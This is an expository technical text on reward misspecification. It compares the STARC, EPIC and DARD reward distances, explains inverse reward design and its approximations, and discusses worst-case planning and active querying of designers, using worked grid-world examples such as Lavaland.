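The worst-case regret is the largest drop in expected true reward, J(π₁) − J(π₂), over all pairs in which the proxy rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Skalse and colleagues divide it by the range of J, the gap between the best and worst policies. For any STARC distance d, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, they prove that

L × d ≤ worst-case regret / range of J ≤ U × d

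as long as the range isn't zero. L and U are positive constants that do not depend on the two rewards. The upper bound means that a small distance is enough to ensure low regret, and the lower bound means that low regret is impossible without one. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards order all policies identically.

The constants depend on the environment and on the choices made in the three steps, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any fixed percentage of lost reward. In the three-action example, the worst-case regret is 19% of the range at a distance of 0.18 and 99% at 1.63, so U must be at least 1.05 and L at most 0.61.

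Any other distance with both upper and lower bounds on regret agrees with STARC up to constant factors. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a significant improvement on STARC is unlikely. This conclusion applies to the definition of regret used here, which Skalse and colleagues describe as fairly strong. A weaker definition might permit a more lenient distance.

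The three-state example shows what STARC adds to a comparison of raw reward values, since a small error there ruined the policy while a much larger one did no harm. The table below gives the distances from the true reward under Value-Adjusted Levelling, using a policy that picks "stay" or "go" at random and a discount factor very close to 1.

| Proxy | STARC distance (0 to 2) | What the proxy's best policy does |
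|---|---|---|
| Goal undervalued by half | 0.13 | Keeps returning to the goal |
| 0.9 at the intermediate state | 1.64 | Keeps returning to the goal |
| 1 at the intermediate state | 1.70 | Stays at the intermediate state |
| 5 at the intermediate state | 1.95 | Stays at the intermediate state |

The proxy in the last row correlates almost perfectly with the true reward over the good policy's visits, but its STARC distance is close to the maximum. STARC can reflect the difference between the two rewards because V depends on the transition function, and therefore on how rarely the agent reaches the goal.

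The proxy that gives 0.9 per step for staying at the intermediate state is far from the true reward, even though both have the same best policy. An agent that makes its rounds nine-tenths of the time and idles in the common state for the rest gets 0.89 per step under this proxy, so the proxy ranks it below an agent that stays at the intermediate state. Under the true reward, the agent that makes its rounds gets 0.87 per step and the one that stays gets −1. Training that stops slightly short of the optimum could produce either policy.

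### EPIC and DARD

Two older distances remove less than STARC does. Gleave and colleagues introduced the first, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are independent draws from a chosen distribution over states, and A is a draw from a chosen distribution over actions. Raising the potential of s lowers both the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so the change cancels when the formula subtracts the average. The potential of s′ cancels in a similar way, and the last term is a constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), a number from 0 to 1.

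EPIC removes scaling and shaping but not redistribution, and it doesn't use the transition function. Gleave and colleagues wanted this independence, since a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment. For the optimal policies of the two rewards, they prove that under any transition function

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K measures how poorly the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make, with 1 being the best possible value. At γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1,600 even with K = 1. If the coverage is spread evenly over a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, K is guaranteed only to be at most 40,000. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is tiny. There is no lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could give one for every environment. If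 the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and even the worst proxy causes no regret.

The choice of coverage data matters a lot. Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Measured with coverage from random actions, two learned rewards were less than 0.07 from the true reward and produced near-expert policies, while two others were more than 0.5 away and produced poor ones. The distances also predicted performance after the researchers moved the wall. But they then built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal. A policy trained on Mirage did about as badly as the worst of the learned rewards.

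| Source of the coverage data | EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.017 |
| An expert | 0.00005 |
| A mixture of the two | 0.397 |

The expert almost never goes near the spot where Mirage is wrong, so the expert's data barely reveal the error. A set of good demonstrations has the same weakness.

Skalse and colleagues found a problem that better coverage doesn't solve. If we shrink a reward and its negative, then add the same large term to both, the two resulting rewards can have opposite preferences even though their correlation is close to 1 and their EPIC distance is close to 0. This happens when the term consists of bonuses and penalties for chance outcomes that average to zero for every action. Gleave and colleagues' bound still holds because the added term also increases ‖R‖, but the regret from optimizing one reward in place of the other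 is the full difference in expected return between the best and worst policies. STARC removes the added term in its first step.

In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object to EPIC's use of impossible transitions. Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it compares rewards on transitions such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function has not been trained on such transitions, so its values there are arbitrary. Wulfe and colleagues replaced the values of a shaped version of the true reward with noise on impossible transitions. In a simulation where an agent dodges bouncing balls, the EPIC distance between this reward and the true one was 0.64 when the coverage distribution came from random actions. A policy trained on the altered reward scored 12.2, better than the 9.6 of a policy trained on the true reward.

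Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), keeps the correlation step but adjusts each reward differently:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′. DARD therefore needs a transition model, which may itself be learned, as well as coverage data. It also assumes that the transitions will stay much the same in deployment. DARD gave the noisy reward a distance of 0. On a simulated robot arm, one learned reward led to a score of 82.3 and another to 32.8. With coverage from random actions, EPIC placed the worse reward closer to the true one (0.165, against 0.182 for the better reward), while DARD correctly placed it farther away (0.064 against 0.050).

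Wulfe and colleagues found DARD unsuitable where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, for instance when a robot moves in tiny steps towards a goal, because noise in the learned reward obscures the real differences. DARD's last term can still pair states that no single action connects, so it does not exclude impossible transitions entirely. Skalse and colleagues construct a three-state loop in which the agent's actions have no effect and two rewards differ only on impossible transitions. DARD gives these rewards a positive distance although they order all policies identically. DARD also has no proven regret bound.

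### Estimating the distances from samples

Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how closely each distance correlated with regret, this time counting only optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with Value-Adjusted Levelling. These figures depend on how size and distance are measured in the last two steps. One poor choice reduced the correlation for EPIC's adjustment to 0.052.

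The advantage is harder to get in a large environment, where the distance has to be estimated from samples. On a simulated robot arm, the STARC estimates put four rewards in the expected order, but the estimated distance between the true reward and one that differed from it only by shaping was 0.90 instead of 0. Skalse and colleagues think this is probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so any noise increases the total. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but they can't show that one is close to the true reward.

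Missing transitions also make EPIC less reliable. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, note that an agent that moves one cell at a time on a 10 × 10 grid can make fewer than 400 transitions, while EPIC's formula averages over at least 10,000. They tested EPIC's adjustment on eight states with rewards that differed only by random shaping, so it should have given the same value every time. The standard deviation was 0 with every transition sampled, 2.84 with a third of them missing, and 7.36 with about three-quarters missing. Their own distance averages over the transitions in the sample and adds terms that cancel the leftover shaping. They rule out STARC for such problems because computing V can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to avoid.

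### Why demonstrations alone are not enough

All these distances compare a proxy with the true reward, so calculating them requires knowing the true reward. In a benchmark, researchers know the true reward because they write it themselves. They generate demonstrations or comparisons from it, give only those to the learning method, and then measure how far the learned reward is from the one they wrote. A theorem can instead assume a true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) does this when it applies STARC to wrong demonstrator models, halving the distance so that it runs from 0 to 1. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that comparison with the true reward is rarely possible outside benchmarks. For example, a recording of someone moving cups contains paths, but not the true reward needed to calculate how far an inferred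 reward is from what the person wants.

A trusted stand-in for the true reward helps if its own error is known. EPIC, DARD and STARC all satisfy the triangle inequality, so if the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, a learned reward at distance 0.1 from the stand-in is at most 0.15 from the true reward. Establishing the 0.05 bound still requires some access to the true reward.

One can also measure the distance between two learned rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar rewards from different methods and giving more credence to the larger groups. This works only if the methods make different mistakes. In the kitchen, two learners that lack a feature for closeness to the person's body may both conclude from her high arcs that she is protecting the laptop. The distance between their rewards would then be close to zero even though both rewards were wrong.

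## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

Measuring the distance from a proxy to the true reward requires the true reward, which designers usually can't write down. Inverse reward design (IRD), which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead starts from the proxy reward and the environment the designer wrote it for. It then infers how likely each of many possible true rewards is to be the one the designer had in mind.

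IRD relies on the way people usually choose rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) collected descriptions of this process from researchers behind eight publications on self-driving cars, and all eight were similar. The researchers wrote a weighted sum of features, trained a policy on it, and adjusted the weights or features until the driving satisfied them. A reward chosen this way is good evidence of what the designer wants in the training environment, where they tested it, but much weaker evidence of what they want in situations that never came up there.

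Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the inference to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". To interpret a written reward this way, we have to consider the rewards the designer could have written instead.

### The inference problem

An IRD problem has five inputs:

- the proxy reward, with weights w̃
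- the training environment, which is a Markov decision process without a reward
- the set of proxies from which the designer could have chosen
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when the robot follows a given proxy in that environment
- the hypothesis space of possible true rewards, with a prior over them

Inverse reward design outputs a posterior over the true reward. The proxies and the true rewards can have different forms. For example, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) used proxies that were weighted sums of features to learn about true rewards that also depended on hundreds of products of features.

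One assumption connects the inputs to the output: a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with a high true reward in the training environment. To turn this into a formula, let φ̃ be the expected features of the robot's behaviour when it follows w̃ in the training environment. If the true weights are w, this behaviour earns w·φ̃ on average. IRD then models the designer as Boltzmann-rational:

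P(w̃ | w) = exp(β_D w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

The designer reliability β_D acts like the inverse temperature in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The designer chooses a proxy at random when β_D is 0 and perfectly when it is infinite. Z̃(w) makes the probabilities of the available proxies sum to one.

IRL applies almost the same model to demonstrations. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat both demonstrations and written rewards as noisy choices from a set of options. A demonstrator chooses among trajectories, while a reward designer chooses among proxies and values each one by the behaviour it produces. They also show that the exponential form describes someone who accepts results that fall short of the best by a certain average amount, and that β is smaller when this shortfall is larger. That seems a fair description of an engineer who tunes weights until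 the driving is good enough.

### A small example

In a made-up example, a robot can take two routes to a target. The short one takes 4 steps and crosses 2 cells of grass, and the long one takes 6 steps on dirt. The designer writes a reward of −1 for each step and −2 for each grass cell. The short route scores −8 and the long one −6, so the robot takes the long route.

Suppose the learner knows that the true reward for each step is −1 but assigns equal probability to true weights of −2 and 0 for grass. The designer could have written either weight, and writing 0 would have sent the robot along the short route. With β_D = 1, the likelihoods are as follows.

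| True weight on grass | True reward of the long route | True reward of the short route | Probability of writing −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | −8 | 88% |
| 0 | −6 | −4 | 12% |

The posterior probability that the designer dislikes grass is therefore 88%.

The robot's actual route earns −6 under both hypotheses, so the numerator of the likelihood, exp(−6), is the same for both. The likelihoods differ only through Z̃(w), which depends on how well the designer could have done with the other proxy. If grass were harmless, the designer could have got a better result with the other proxy than by writing −2.

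### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

In general, the posterior is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β_D w·φ̃) / Z̃(w), with Z̃(w) = ∫ exp(β_D w·φ̃(v)) dv

Here v ranges over all the proxies the designer could have written, and φ̃(v) denotes the expected features of the behaviour that v produces.

In Bayesian calculations, the constant that makes the posterior sum to one is often impossible to compute. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common family of sampling methods, avoids computing it by moving between candidates according to the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The constant is the same for both candidates, so it cancels, but Z̃(w) changes with w and therefore stays in the ratio.

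Murray, Ghahramani and MacKay call such a posterior doubly intractable in *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2006) because the sampler is exact only after infinitely many steps, and each step itself requires an infeasible calculation. *Scalable Bernoulli Factory MCMC for Intractable Marginalised Posteriors* (2025) similarly explains the term by pointing to a second unknown constant in addition to the usual one.

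In IRD, computing even one term of Z̃(w) takes a lot of computation, because finding φ̃(v) requires working out how the robot would behave under v. Mindermann and colleagues reduce this computation by planning once for each proxy, storing the resulting trajectories and reusing them for every candidate true reward. The posterior's own normalizing constant requires no further planning.

### Two ways to approximate it

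The first approximation replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β_D w·φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β_D w·φᵢ)

φᵢ is the feature total that the robot obtains by optimising the i-th sampled proxy, and φ_w is the total it obtains by optimising the candidate w itself. The preprint by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prints the first term without the exponential, and their published version has the exponential but omits β_D. The formula above follows Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, where the two terms have the same form.

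Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that including the candidate helped. The thesis suggests that this is because the largest term of a sum of exponentials often approximates the whole sum reasonably well, and no achievable behaviour scores higher under w than the one that optimises w. The robot's behaviour under the sampled proxies needs to be computed only once, but each new candidate adds one planning problem.

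The second approximation replaces the designer's alternatives with all possible trajectories:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × [exp(w·φ̃) / Σ_ξ exp(w·φ(ξ))]^β_D

The expression in brackets is the probability that maximum-entropy IRL gives to a demonstration with features φ̃. Raising it to the power β_D, which is larger for a more reliable designer, is equivalent to observing β_D such demonstrations. The robot works out what it would do under the proxy in the training environment, treats the result as β_D imagined demonstrations, and runs IRL.

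The two approximations can disagree when several proxies produce the same behaviour. In the grass example, suppose the designer had four proxies to choose from and three of them led to the long route. Z̃(w) would count that route three times, and the posterior probability that the designer dislikes grass would fall from 88% to 77%. The second approximation counts each route once, so it would still give 88%. Jeon and colleagues warn that inference can get worse when a learner has to guess the set of options. This is a practical concern for IRD because designers rarely record the rewards they could have written.

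### A feature that never occurs in training

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a feature on every training trajectory does not change the posterior. The addition multiplies the numerator and the normalising constant by the same factor, so the factor cancels. A feature that takes the same value on every training trajectory therefore provides no information about its weight.

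Lava in their navigation example is a case of this. The training maps contain only grass, dirt and targets, so every trajectory crosses zero lava cells. Whatever the lava weight is, it contributes

w_lava × 0 = 0

to the exponent in the numerator and to every exponent in Z̃(w). The likelihood is thus the same for every lava weight, and multiplying a prior by a constant doesn't change it.

Suppose the prior gives one third each to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10, independently of the weight on grass. Combining this with the grass example gives six hypotheses, each with a prior probability of 17%. Their posterior probabilities are:

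| True weight on lava | Grass weight −2 | Grass weight 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 29% | 4% |
| 0 | 29% | 4% |
| +10 | 29% | 4% |

The proxy gives the learner information about grass, but each lava weight still has a probability of one third because the grass and lava weights are independent under the prior. The evidence about grass would also shift the probabilities for lava if, under the prior, people who dislike grass usually dislike lava too.

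The number the designer wrote for lava makes no difference either. This protects the robot when the designer forgot about lava and wrote 0. But if a careful designer anticipated lava and wrote −10 without testing it, IRD discards that information too.

A weight can remain uncertain even when its feature occurs in training. Mindermann and colleagues imagine Alice, who is designing a reward for an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. She tunes the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in the training set, a $7 nonstop, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly chose one. IRD can infer that the $7 flight was the best one available, but not whether she would prefer a cheap overnight flight to a more expensive daytime one.

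They solve this by asking Alice to choose between a few rewards at a time, including ones that lead to flights she wouldn't normally pick. If one reward selects a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight, her choice is evidence of whether she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight. In their simulations, asking about small sets of randomly chosen rewards led to better performance in new environments than ordinary IRD after as few as five questions. But the simulated designer followed the IRD likelihood exactly, so the result doesn't show how well people would answer.

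### The spread of predicted rewards

The posterior contains many possible reward functions, and each assigns a value to any new state. Where these values agree, the proxy can be wrong only if the whole hypothesis space shares its error. Where they differ widely, the training environment didn't determine the reward, and the proxy's value may be badly wrong. The spread of the values is therefore a local measure of possible misspecification, and unlike a distance between rewards, it doesn't require the true reward.

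For rewards that are linear in the features, the standard deviation of the predictions at a state s is

√(φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s))

where Σ is the matrix of posterior variances and covariances of the weights. In the example, each new cell costs one step plus whatever its terrain is worth.

| Terrain | Average predicted reward | Spread before seeing the proxy | Spread after seeing the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
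| Dirt | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | −2.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Lava | −1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Lava has the same average reward as dirt because its possible penalty and possible bonus cancel. The two differ only in the spread of their possible rewards, so a robot that plans with the average alone will take a shortcut through lava.

The covariances in Σ matter when features always occur together in training. Suppose two target sensors always agreed in training. The training behaviour may reveal that their weights add up to 10 but not how that total is divided. If the weights are equally likely to be 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or 0 and 10, then a cell that both sensors identify as a target has a predicted reward of 10 and a spread of zero. A cell that only the first sensor identifies as a target could be worth 10, 5 or 0, so its spread is 4.1. The spread therefore identifies a state where signals conflict, even though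 each signal was common in training.

A large spread doesn't always matter for the robot's decisions. If every available path crosses exactly one lava cell, the unknown lava weight changes all their rewards equally and can't affect which path is best. Relatedly, Hadfield-Menell points out that rewards sampled from the posterior are not directly comparable, because shifting the training features changes the rewards' absolute level but not the evidence for them. The samples need a common reference point, such as a chosen starting state that has the same reward in every sample. We can then measure the spread of a path's reward relative to that reference.

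The prior alone determines the size of the spread for a feature that never varied in training. If the possible lava weights were −1, 0 and +1, the spread would be 0.8 instead of 8.2, even though the designer's tests would be the same. The spread also doesn't measure how wrong the proxy is, because the true lava weight might be 0, in which case a proxy that ignores lava is correct.

### When the true reward is outside the hypothesis space

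A small spread is reassuring only if the prior includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that represents terrain by its red, green and blue values. The true reward is unlikely to be a weighted sum of three colour values, so no posterior over such sums will be close to it. Similarly, if the kitchen robot lacks a feature for closeness to the person's body, all its candidate rewards could give similar values to a path that passes too close to her.

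Mindermann and colleagues observed this failure in a simulation. The true reward included products of features, but one version of their method assumed a plain weighted sum. After a series of questions, this version had a narrow posterior but performed poorly in new environments. More evidence had reduced its uncertainty without correcting the error, as happens with any Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all wrong.

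### When the training environment is wrong or unknown

IRD also requires an accurate description of the environment where the designer tested the proxy. Suppose the designer saw only lava-free maps and wrote 0 for lava, but the learner mistakenly assumes that a training map had lava on a 4-step route and a 6-step detour around it. Under this proxy, the robot would have crossed the lava. If the designer could have written either 0 or −10, and β_D is 1, the learner's probabilities become:

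| True weight on lava | Prior | Posterior with the correct map | Posterior with the wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 33% | 33% | 0.02% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 47% |
| +10 | 33% | 33% | 53% |

The mistaken learner has almost ruled out that lava is harmful, because it treats the designer's failure to consider lava as approval.

Descriptions of training environments are often incomplete. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined ten papers in detail and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step. It relied on correspondence for the missing details of the other nine. A company could record these details for its own systems, but anyone applying IRD to an older or published reward may have to guess them.

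Other models of misspecification don't link the proxy to an environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment given the true reward, so knowing the environment wouldn't help us interpret the proxy. This assumption might suit a reward that someone writes from general principles, while IRD better suits one that an engineer tunes by watching a robot.

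A designer can also improve the evidence by testing in more informative environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that actively chooses these environments. With a simulated designer and six different starting environments, the average reward under the posterior performed better than the proxy. Active selection also beat choosing environments at random or by a rule of thumb for difficulty. Some useful environments did not look difficult. On one nearly empty road, two other vehicles were enough to make the self-driving car crash.

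### How designers make mistakes

The likelihood treats a designer's errors as random noise. Errors that reduce the true reward more are less likely, but the designer has no tendency to repeat the same kind of error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the model is simple and that real designers may have systematic biases.

The difference matters when a designer writes several rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them by multiplying their likelihoods. This assumes that the designer's errors are independent given the true reward. In the grass example, one map gives odds of 7.4 to 1 that the designer dislikes grass, so five such maps give about 22,000 to 1. If the same misconception led to all five rewards, the five maps provide only as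 much evidence as one.

Setting β_D too high has a similar effect. Raising it from 1 to 5 with a single map also produces odds of about 22,000 to 1. Mindermann and colleagues note that too low a value uses the evidence inefficiently, too high a value can cause overfitting, and the right value may depend on the application.

Ratner and colleagues tested their method with people recruited online. In one experiment, 30 participants used sliders to set weights for a robot moving around five grid maps. In another, 60 participants set weights for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid a person and a vase. Each participant wrote one reward for all the environments and a separate reward for each environment. IRD combined the separate rewards into a posterior, and the robot used the posterior's average in new environments.

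Across the two experiments, writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average and led to 70% less regret than using the single reward as written. Part of the improvement came from the inference, since applying IRD to the single reward on the grid maps also reduced regret, though by less than writing separate rewards did.

Another experiment, with 80 participants, supports the idea that the environment determines how much a proxy reveals about the intended reward. Regret was lower when fewer possible rewards produced the desired path on each training map. Designing a proxy for such maps is harder, but a successful one rules out more alternatives.

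These experiments give some encouragement about people's ability to choose weights, but they don't test the mistake that motivated IRD. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired trajectory in every training environment so that everyone had the same goal. Participants had to find weights that reproduced the trajectory, but they didn't have to decide what good behaviour was.

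## Acting on uncertainty about the reward

Inverse reward design (IRD) gives a robot a posterior over the true reward, but the robot still has to choose a path. Suppose the designer tested only on maps without lava, so the posterior still gives one third each to lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. A shortcut to the target crosses two lava cells, and a detour on dirt costs 4 in extra steps. Leaving out the costs that both routes share, their rewards are:

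| Route | Lava weight −10 | Lava weight 0 | Lava weight +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −20 | 0 | +20 | 0 | −20 |
| Detour | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A robot that maximises its average reward over the posterior takes the shortcut. Because the reward is linear in the weights, this is the same as planning with the average weights. The average lava weight here is 0, which is what a designer who forgot about lava would have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning this way ignores the uncertainty recovered by the inference. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward takes the detour, giving up 4 on average to rule out a loss of 20.

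The same rule makes the robot avoid gold. If the unfamiliar terrain is gold worth +10 per cell, the detour earns 24 less than the shortcut. The robot cannot treat lava and gold differently, because neither appeared in training and the posterior is the same for both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

Worst-case planning also ignores how probable the worst case is. If the lava weight were either −10 or 0, a planner using the average weight would take the detour only if −10 had a probability above 20%, while a strict worst-case planner would take it at any probability above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the worst case over weights sampled from the posterior, so the result depends on the number of samples. A weight with a probability of one in a thousand has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100 samples.

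### Whole paths or single steps

There are two ways to take the minimum over the sampled weights w₁, w₂, and so on:

- per trajectory: maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)
- per time step: maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

The per-trajectory rule scores a whole path under the single sampled reward that is worst for it, while the per-step rule uses the worst sampled reward for each step separately. Suppose one sample gives lava −10 and ice +10, and another reverses the signs. A path that crosses one cell of each has a total reward of 0 under both samples, so the per-trajectory rule selects it over a detour with a total reward of −4. The per-step rule counts −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, so it selects the detour, even though neither sample gives the path a total of −20.

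The per-step rule did substantially better when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two, although it looks needlessly pessimistic here. They suspect this is because their posterior samples were only approximate. The per-trajectory rule needs a single sample that captures the worst case for both lava and ice, while the per-step rule can take each worst case from a different sample. If lava and ice each independently have weights of −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, there is about a 31% chance that none of ten samples has both at −10, but only about a 3% chance that at least one terrain is never at −10.

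The per-step rule is also easier to compute, because it gives each cell a fixed worst-case reward that an ordinary planner can use. The per-trajectory minimum doesn't split into a reward for each cell, so it needs a different method, such as linear programming.

### Choosing a reference point

Adding the same constant to the features of every path doesn't change the IRD posterior or which path has the highest average reward. It can change which path has the highest worst-case reward, because the constant changes the paths' rewards by a different amount under each sampled reward function.

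With the same posterior and planning rule, changing the reference option can change the robot's route. If we measure both routes relative to the detour, the detour is worth 0 under every hypothesis and the shortcut is worth −16, 4 or 24. The shortcut's worst case is −16, so the robot takes the detour. If we measure them relative to the shortcut, the shortcut is worth 0 and the detour is worth 16, −4 or −24. The detour's worst case is now −24, so the robot drives over the lava. In general, the robot chooses the reference option unless another option beats it under every sampled reward.

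Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points:

- *The initial state.* Every sampled reward gives the starting state a value of zero, so a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.
- *The training behaviour.* The average features of the robot's behaviour in training count as zero, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- *The other available paths.* Each sampled reward is shifted by the logarithm of its normalising constant, the Z of the Boltzmann formula. A path's shifted reward is then the log of the probability that a Boltzmann-rational agent would choose it, so the robot looks for a path that compares well with the alternatives under every sample.

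Using the training behaviour as the default worked best. Inverse Reward Design attributes this to the similarity between its training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a familiar kind of path around the new terrain. The paper suggests that the right default will depend on the situation. A robot moved to a very different building might have no path resembling its training, and staying still is not a safe default for a car on a motorway.

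### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The baseline was a literal optimiser, a robot that maximised the written reward. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava.

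In two conditions, the robot had direct features for the terrain. One condition had a separate indicator for each terrain type, including lava, whose weight could not be inferred from the training maps. In the other, two sensors each reported grass, dirt or target. They always agreed in training, but in the test the first sensor reported lava as grass and the second reported it as a target. A literal optimiser whose reward relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. Under IRD, a reward that relied on the first sensor was just as likely, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

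The other two conditions were more realistic because nobody had built an indicator for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The designer wanted +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the *raw observations* condition, a linear regression on 1,000 examples of these three familiar terrains predicted the reward from the 50 numbers. In the *classifier features* condition, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

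With direct features, the IRD robot entered lava less often than the literal optimiser, whether lava was new or disguised as a target. The pattern was much the same with raw observations, which is more impressive because no feature identified lava. Lava produced readings unlike those of the familiar terrains, and rewards that penalised these readings fitted the designer's choice as well as rewards that did not. The results appear only in bar charts, without exact percentages.

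Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier has no label for lava, so it must label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. If it mistakes a lava cell for a target 10% of the time, a map with five lava cells contains at least one false target 41% of the time, and a literal optimiser may head for it. IRD also did worse, because the training behaviour came from planning on the labels, which are not a linear function of the 50 numbers. IRD had to infer a linear reward on those numbers that reproduced this behaviour and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

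The experiment supports the claim that caution keeps a robot out of unfamiliar terrain, but it doesn't measure how much reward the robot loses by being cautious. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, and no map contained unfamiliar terrain worth visiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the planning rule by comparing the options on the two direct-feature conditions, so the results for those conditions may slightly overstate how well the rule works.

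### Asking the designer

A robot that is uncertain about the reward can act cautiously, but it can do better by learning more about the reward first. If it could learn the lava weight before setting out, it would take the detour when the weight was −10 and the shortcut otherwise, earning −4, 0 or 20. It would earn 5.3 on average, compared with 0 for planning on the average and −4 for planning on the worst case.

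In Active Inverse Reward Design, Mindermann and colleagues ask the designer to choose among a few rewards at a time. This can extract more information than a single free choice from all the rewards. With ten rewards available, a perfect designer's free choice has only ten possible outcomes, and repeating the question adds nothing. Asking the designer to compare the rewards two at a time can eventually recover their complete order, which is one of about 3.6 million possible orders.

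The algorithm picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is, and the average runs over the posterior. The subtraction gives no credit to questions whose answers are unpredictable only because the designer would be guessing. If two rewards lead to the same path, the designer picks between them at random whatever the true reward is, so the answer has one bit of entropy both before and after the subtracted term fixes the true reward, and the gain is zero. In the earlier grass example, the designer chose between a reward that led to the long route and one that led to the short route. Before any evidence, that answer also has one bit of entropy. Once the true grass weight is fixed, the designer picks the reward that matches it 88% of the time, which leaves 0.53 bits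 of entropy and a gain of 0.47 bits.

Checking every possible question would take too long, because a pool of 100 rewards has about 75 million sets of five. The algorithm instead starts with one random reward and keeps adding whichever reward raises the gain most, which takes about 500 evaluations. All the planning happens beforehand, once for each reward in the pool, so the designer doesn't have to wait for it.

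The rewards in a set can be hard to compare when they differ in many weights at once, so Mindermann and colleagues also let the designer tune one to three weights while the others stay fixed. The algorithm chooses which weights to leave free and sets the fixed ones to values that make the designer's answer informative.

They tested both kinds of question with a simulated designer, on a choice among 100 flights with 20 features each and on a 10 × 10 grid containing 20 objects to approach or avoid. After each of 20 questions, the robot planned in 100 new environments using the average of the posterior. Actively chosen sets of five led to lower regret than random sets or ordinary IRD, and the step-by-step search did as well as picking the best of 10,000 random questions. Even questions with a single free weight were effective. Larger sets did better early on, though this comparison assumed that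 people choose from a long list as accurately as from a short one.

Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that none of these questions can determine the value of lava. The training environment contains no lava, so the expected information gain about its weight is zero until someone adds lava to the environment.

### A separate reward for each environment

In the divide-and-conquer method of Ratner and colleagues, the designer writes one reward per environment and IRD combines them. This method can use such a map. Suppose a second training map contains the shortcut over two lava cells and the detour, and the designer could write a lava weight of −10 or 0. She writes −10, and the robot takes the detour. With a designer reliability of 1, the probability that the true weight is −10 rises from one third to 98%. The average lava weight is then about −9.8, so even a robot that plans using the average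 avoids the shortcut. The robot would also drive over gold if the designer had approved of that on a map with gold.

Ratner and colleagues plan with the average reward because they aim to make reward design easier rather than to protect the robot from surprises. To sample from the combined posterior, they estimate the normalising constant from a random sample of rewards, as in the first IRD approximation.

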